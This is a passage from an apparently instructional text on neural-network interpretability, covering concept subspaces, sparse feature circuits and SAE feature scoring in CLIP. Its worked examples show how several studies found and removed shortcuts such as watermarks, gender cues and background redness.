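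To correct the network, the researchers subtracted from the carton score only the part of the subspace's relevance that exceeded its average for cartons, because the subspace also carried some legitimate evidence. They then pasted watermarks onto 25% of the pictures from four classes that the network tends to confuse with cartons, including safes. The watermarks lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%, and the correction recovered 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on pictures with pasted watermarks recovered 4.8 points, but someone must first make those pictures. The DRSA correction needed a person to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps, but no labels or retraining.

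### Relevances that add up

A subspace's relevance is easiest to interpret in the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Removing a subspace there lowers the score by exactly that subspace's contribution. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben and colleagues, 2023) builds on this. It groups activation vectors into clusters and uses the main directions of each cluster as a concept. An extra subspace holds whatever the concepts leave out, so the relevances add up to the class score. Separate maps show where a concept is active and where it is relevant.

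Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, found these maps blocky and hard to read. They build the clusters from objects and parts outlined by a segmentation model, and adapt the network's convolutions so that the blanked-out surroundings affect the result less. Their illustration of the method gives a completeness of 0.66, so about a third of what the class weights respond to lies outside every concept found. Such a figure is a useful warning that neither network dissection nor TCAV provides. But high completeness does not guarantee good concepts, since the merged feature accounts for all of image A's score.

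### One direction to read a concept and another to write it

The formula for a direction's contribution uses d both to measure how much of the concept is present and to find its effect. The earlier distinction between filters and patterns suggests that these jobs can need different directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore learn two directions for each concept. The decoding direction w reads the concept from the activations, as a filter does, and the encoding direction s is the direction in which the concept changes them, as a pattern is. The contribution becomes

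R = (w · x)·(s · ∇f).

In the glare example, glare raises the grass unit and the text unit equally. The filter is w = (0, 1, −1) and the pattern is s = (0, 1, 0). Adding a glare of 1 to image A gives (3, 4, 1) and a score of 4. The filter's output is 3, the correct amount of grass, and the score's sensitivity along the pattern is 0, so grass contributes 0. If the filter were scaled to length 1 and used as both filter and pattern, the contribution would be (3/√2) × (2/√2) = 3, and grass would appear to supply most of the score.

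Doumanoglou and colleagues compute this product for each part of the image, which gives a map of each concept's contribution. They find the decoding directions by clustering unlabelled activations so that each image patch belongs to few clusters. The training objective also links activations on which the concept detectors are uncertain to uncertain class predictions, so the network's weights influence the search. They then use network dissection to name the concepts. According to the paper, the method recovers known pairs of directions in artificial data and, in real networks, often finds more interpretable concepts than PCA.

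SAEs already have such a pair in each feature's encoder and decoder weights. (The terms are confusing here, since the SAE's encoder corresponds to the decoding direction.)

### Circuits of SAE features

Marks and colleagues used gradients to find the SAE features behind a language model's behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention layers, the feed-forward blocks and the activations between them in Pythia-70M. They then estimated the effect of replacing or removing each feature and kept those with the largest estimates. The method also estimates the effect one feature has through another, producing a graph they call a sparse feature circuit.

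The simple gradient estimate was generally accurate but too low in the first layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten steps, as in integrated gradients. They treated each SAE's error as an extra part of the model because these errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

In one test, the verb-agreement task that Jafari and colleagues also used, fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because a single error term can hold much of a layer's information. Without the error terms for the activations between layers, performance collapsed.

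A more practical test involved a planted shortcut. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers, inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They removed these 55 and tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

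| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by their effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by their effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
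| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Removing the features chosen by hand nearly eliminated the shortcut without any labels that distinguished gender from profession. The selections by effect on gender used such labels but still had lower accuracy in the worst group. The researchers also planned to choose neurons by hand, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

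This is some of the best evidence that contribution scores and SAE features work well together. Gradients narrowed a huge dictionary to a list that people could read, people named the features, and ablation tested the result. But the model was tiny, and gender is an easy concept to recognise. If the important features had mixed gender with profession, as the merged feature mixes grass with fur, removing them would have damaged both.

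### Scoring features in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues applied the same formula, activation times gradient, to an SAE with 30,000 features on the last layer of CLIP's image model. The output they explained was CLIP's measure of how well an image matches a text, such as "cabbage butterfly". On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, they zeroed features in order of their scores, and also started with every feature at zero and added features back. They report that the output fell and recovered faster with this score than with alternatives such as activation strength, integrated gradients and the Logit Lens. The Logit Lens compares a feature's direction with the text and ignores the image.

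CLIP's output is a cosine similarity, so the contributions of all the parts add up to about zero, not to the output. This is because making an image's activations 1% larger doesn't change their direction and so, apart from a small constant term, doesn't change the output. Suppose an image is represented by (3, 1), where the first feature matches the text exactly and the second is unrelated to it. The similarity is 0.95, but the features' contributions are only 0.09 and −0.09. Removing the first feature would lower the similarity to 0. The score can badly underestimate a feature that dominates an image, although this should be rarer when 64 features are active at once, as in this SAE.

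Dreyer and colleagues used the scores to search for mistakes automatically. For each class, they recorded how relevant each feature normally was, then looked for pictures from other classes with a feature whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above normal. They checked the results by hand and found over 220 failure cases. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from writing in the picture or misleading visual cues.

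Naming the features in such a list is harder in a transformer, because attention mixes information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature that they named "despair". It was most active on a patch of background, but relevance passed back from the feature to the image highlighted spilled pills. In the layer where such mismatches were most common, about 14 of the 100 features they inspected were active in places that did not match the evidence for them. AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, was better than plain or integrated gradients at finding the patches that restored a feature's activation. Relevance used this way explains why a feature is active, but not whether it affects the output. Adding a score for the feature's contribution to the output would give SAE features the same kind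 of explanation that CRP gives channels.

Dreyer and colleagues also examined a melanoma classifier trained on the image representations of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Two of the most relevant features represented a red or pink tint in the background, with average relevances of 4.9% and 2.8%. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Changing the colour altered the diagnosis for about a fifth of the melanomas, even though the two features had average relevances of only a few per cent.

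To correct this, they computed a pattern CAV from images that activated the redness feature strongly and images that activated it weakly, and added random amounts of that direction to the training data. After retraining, adding red lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.
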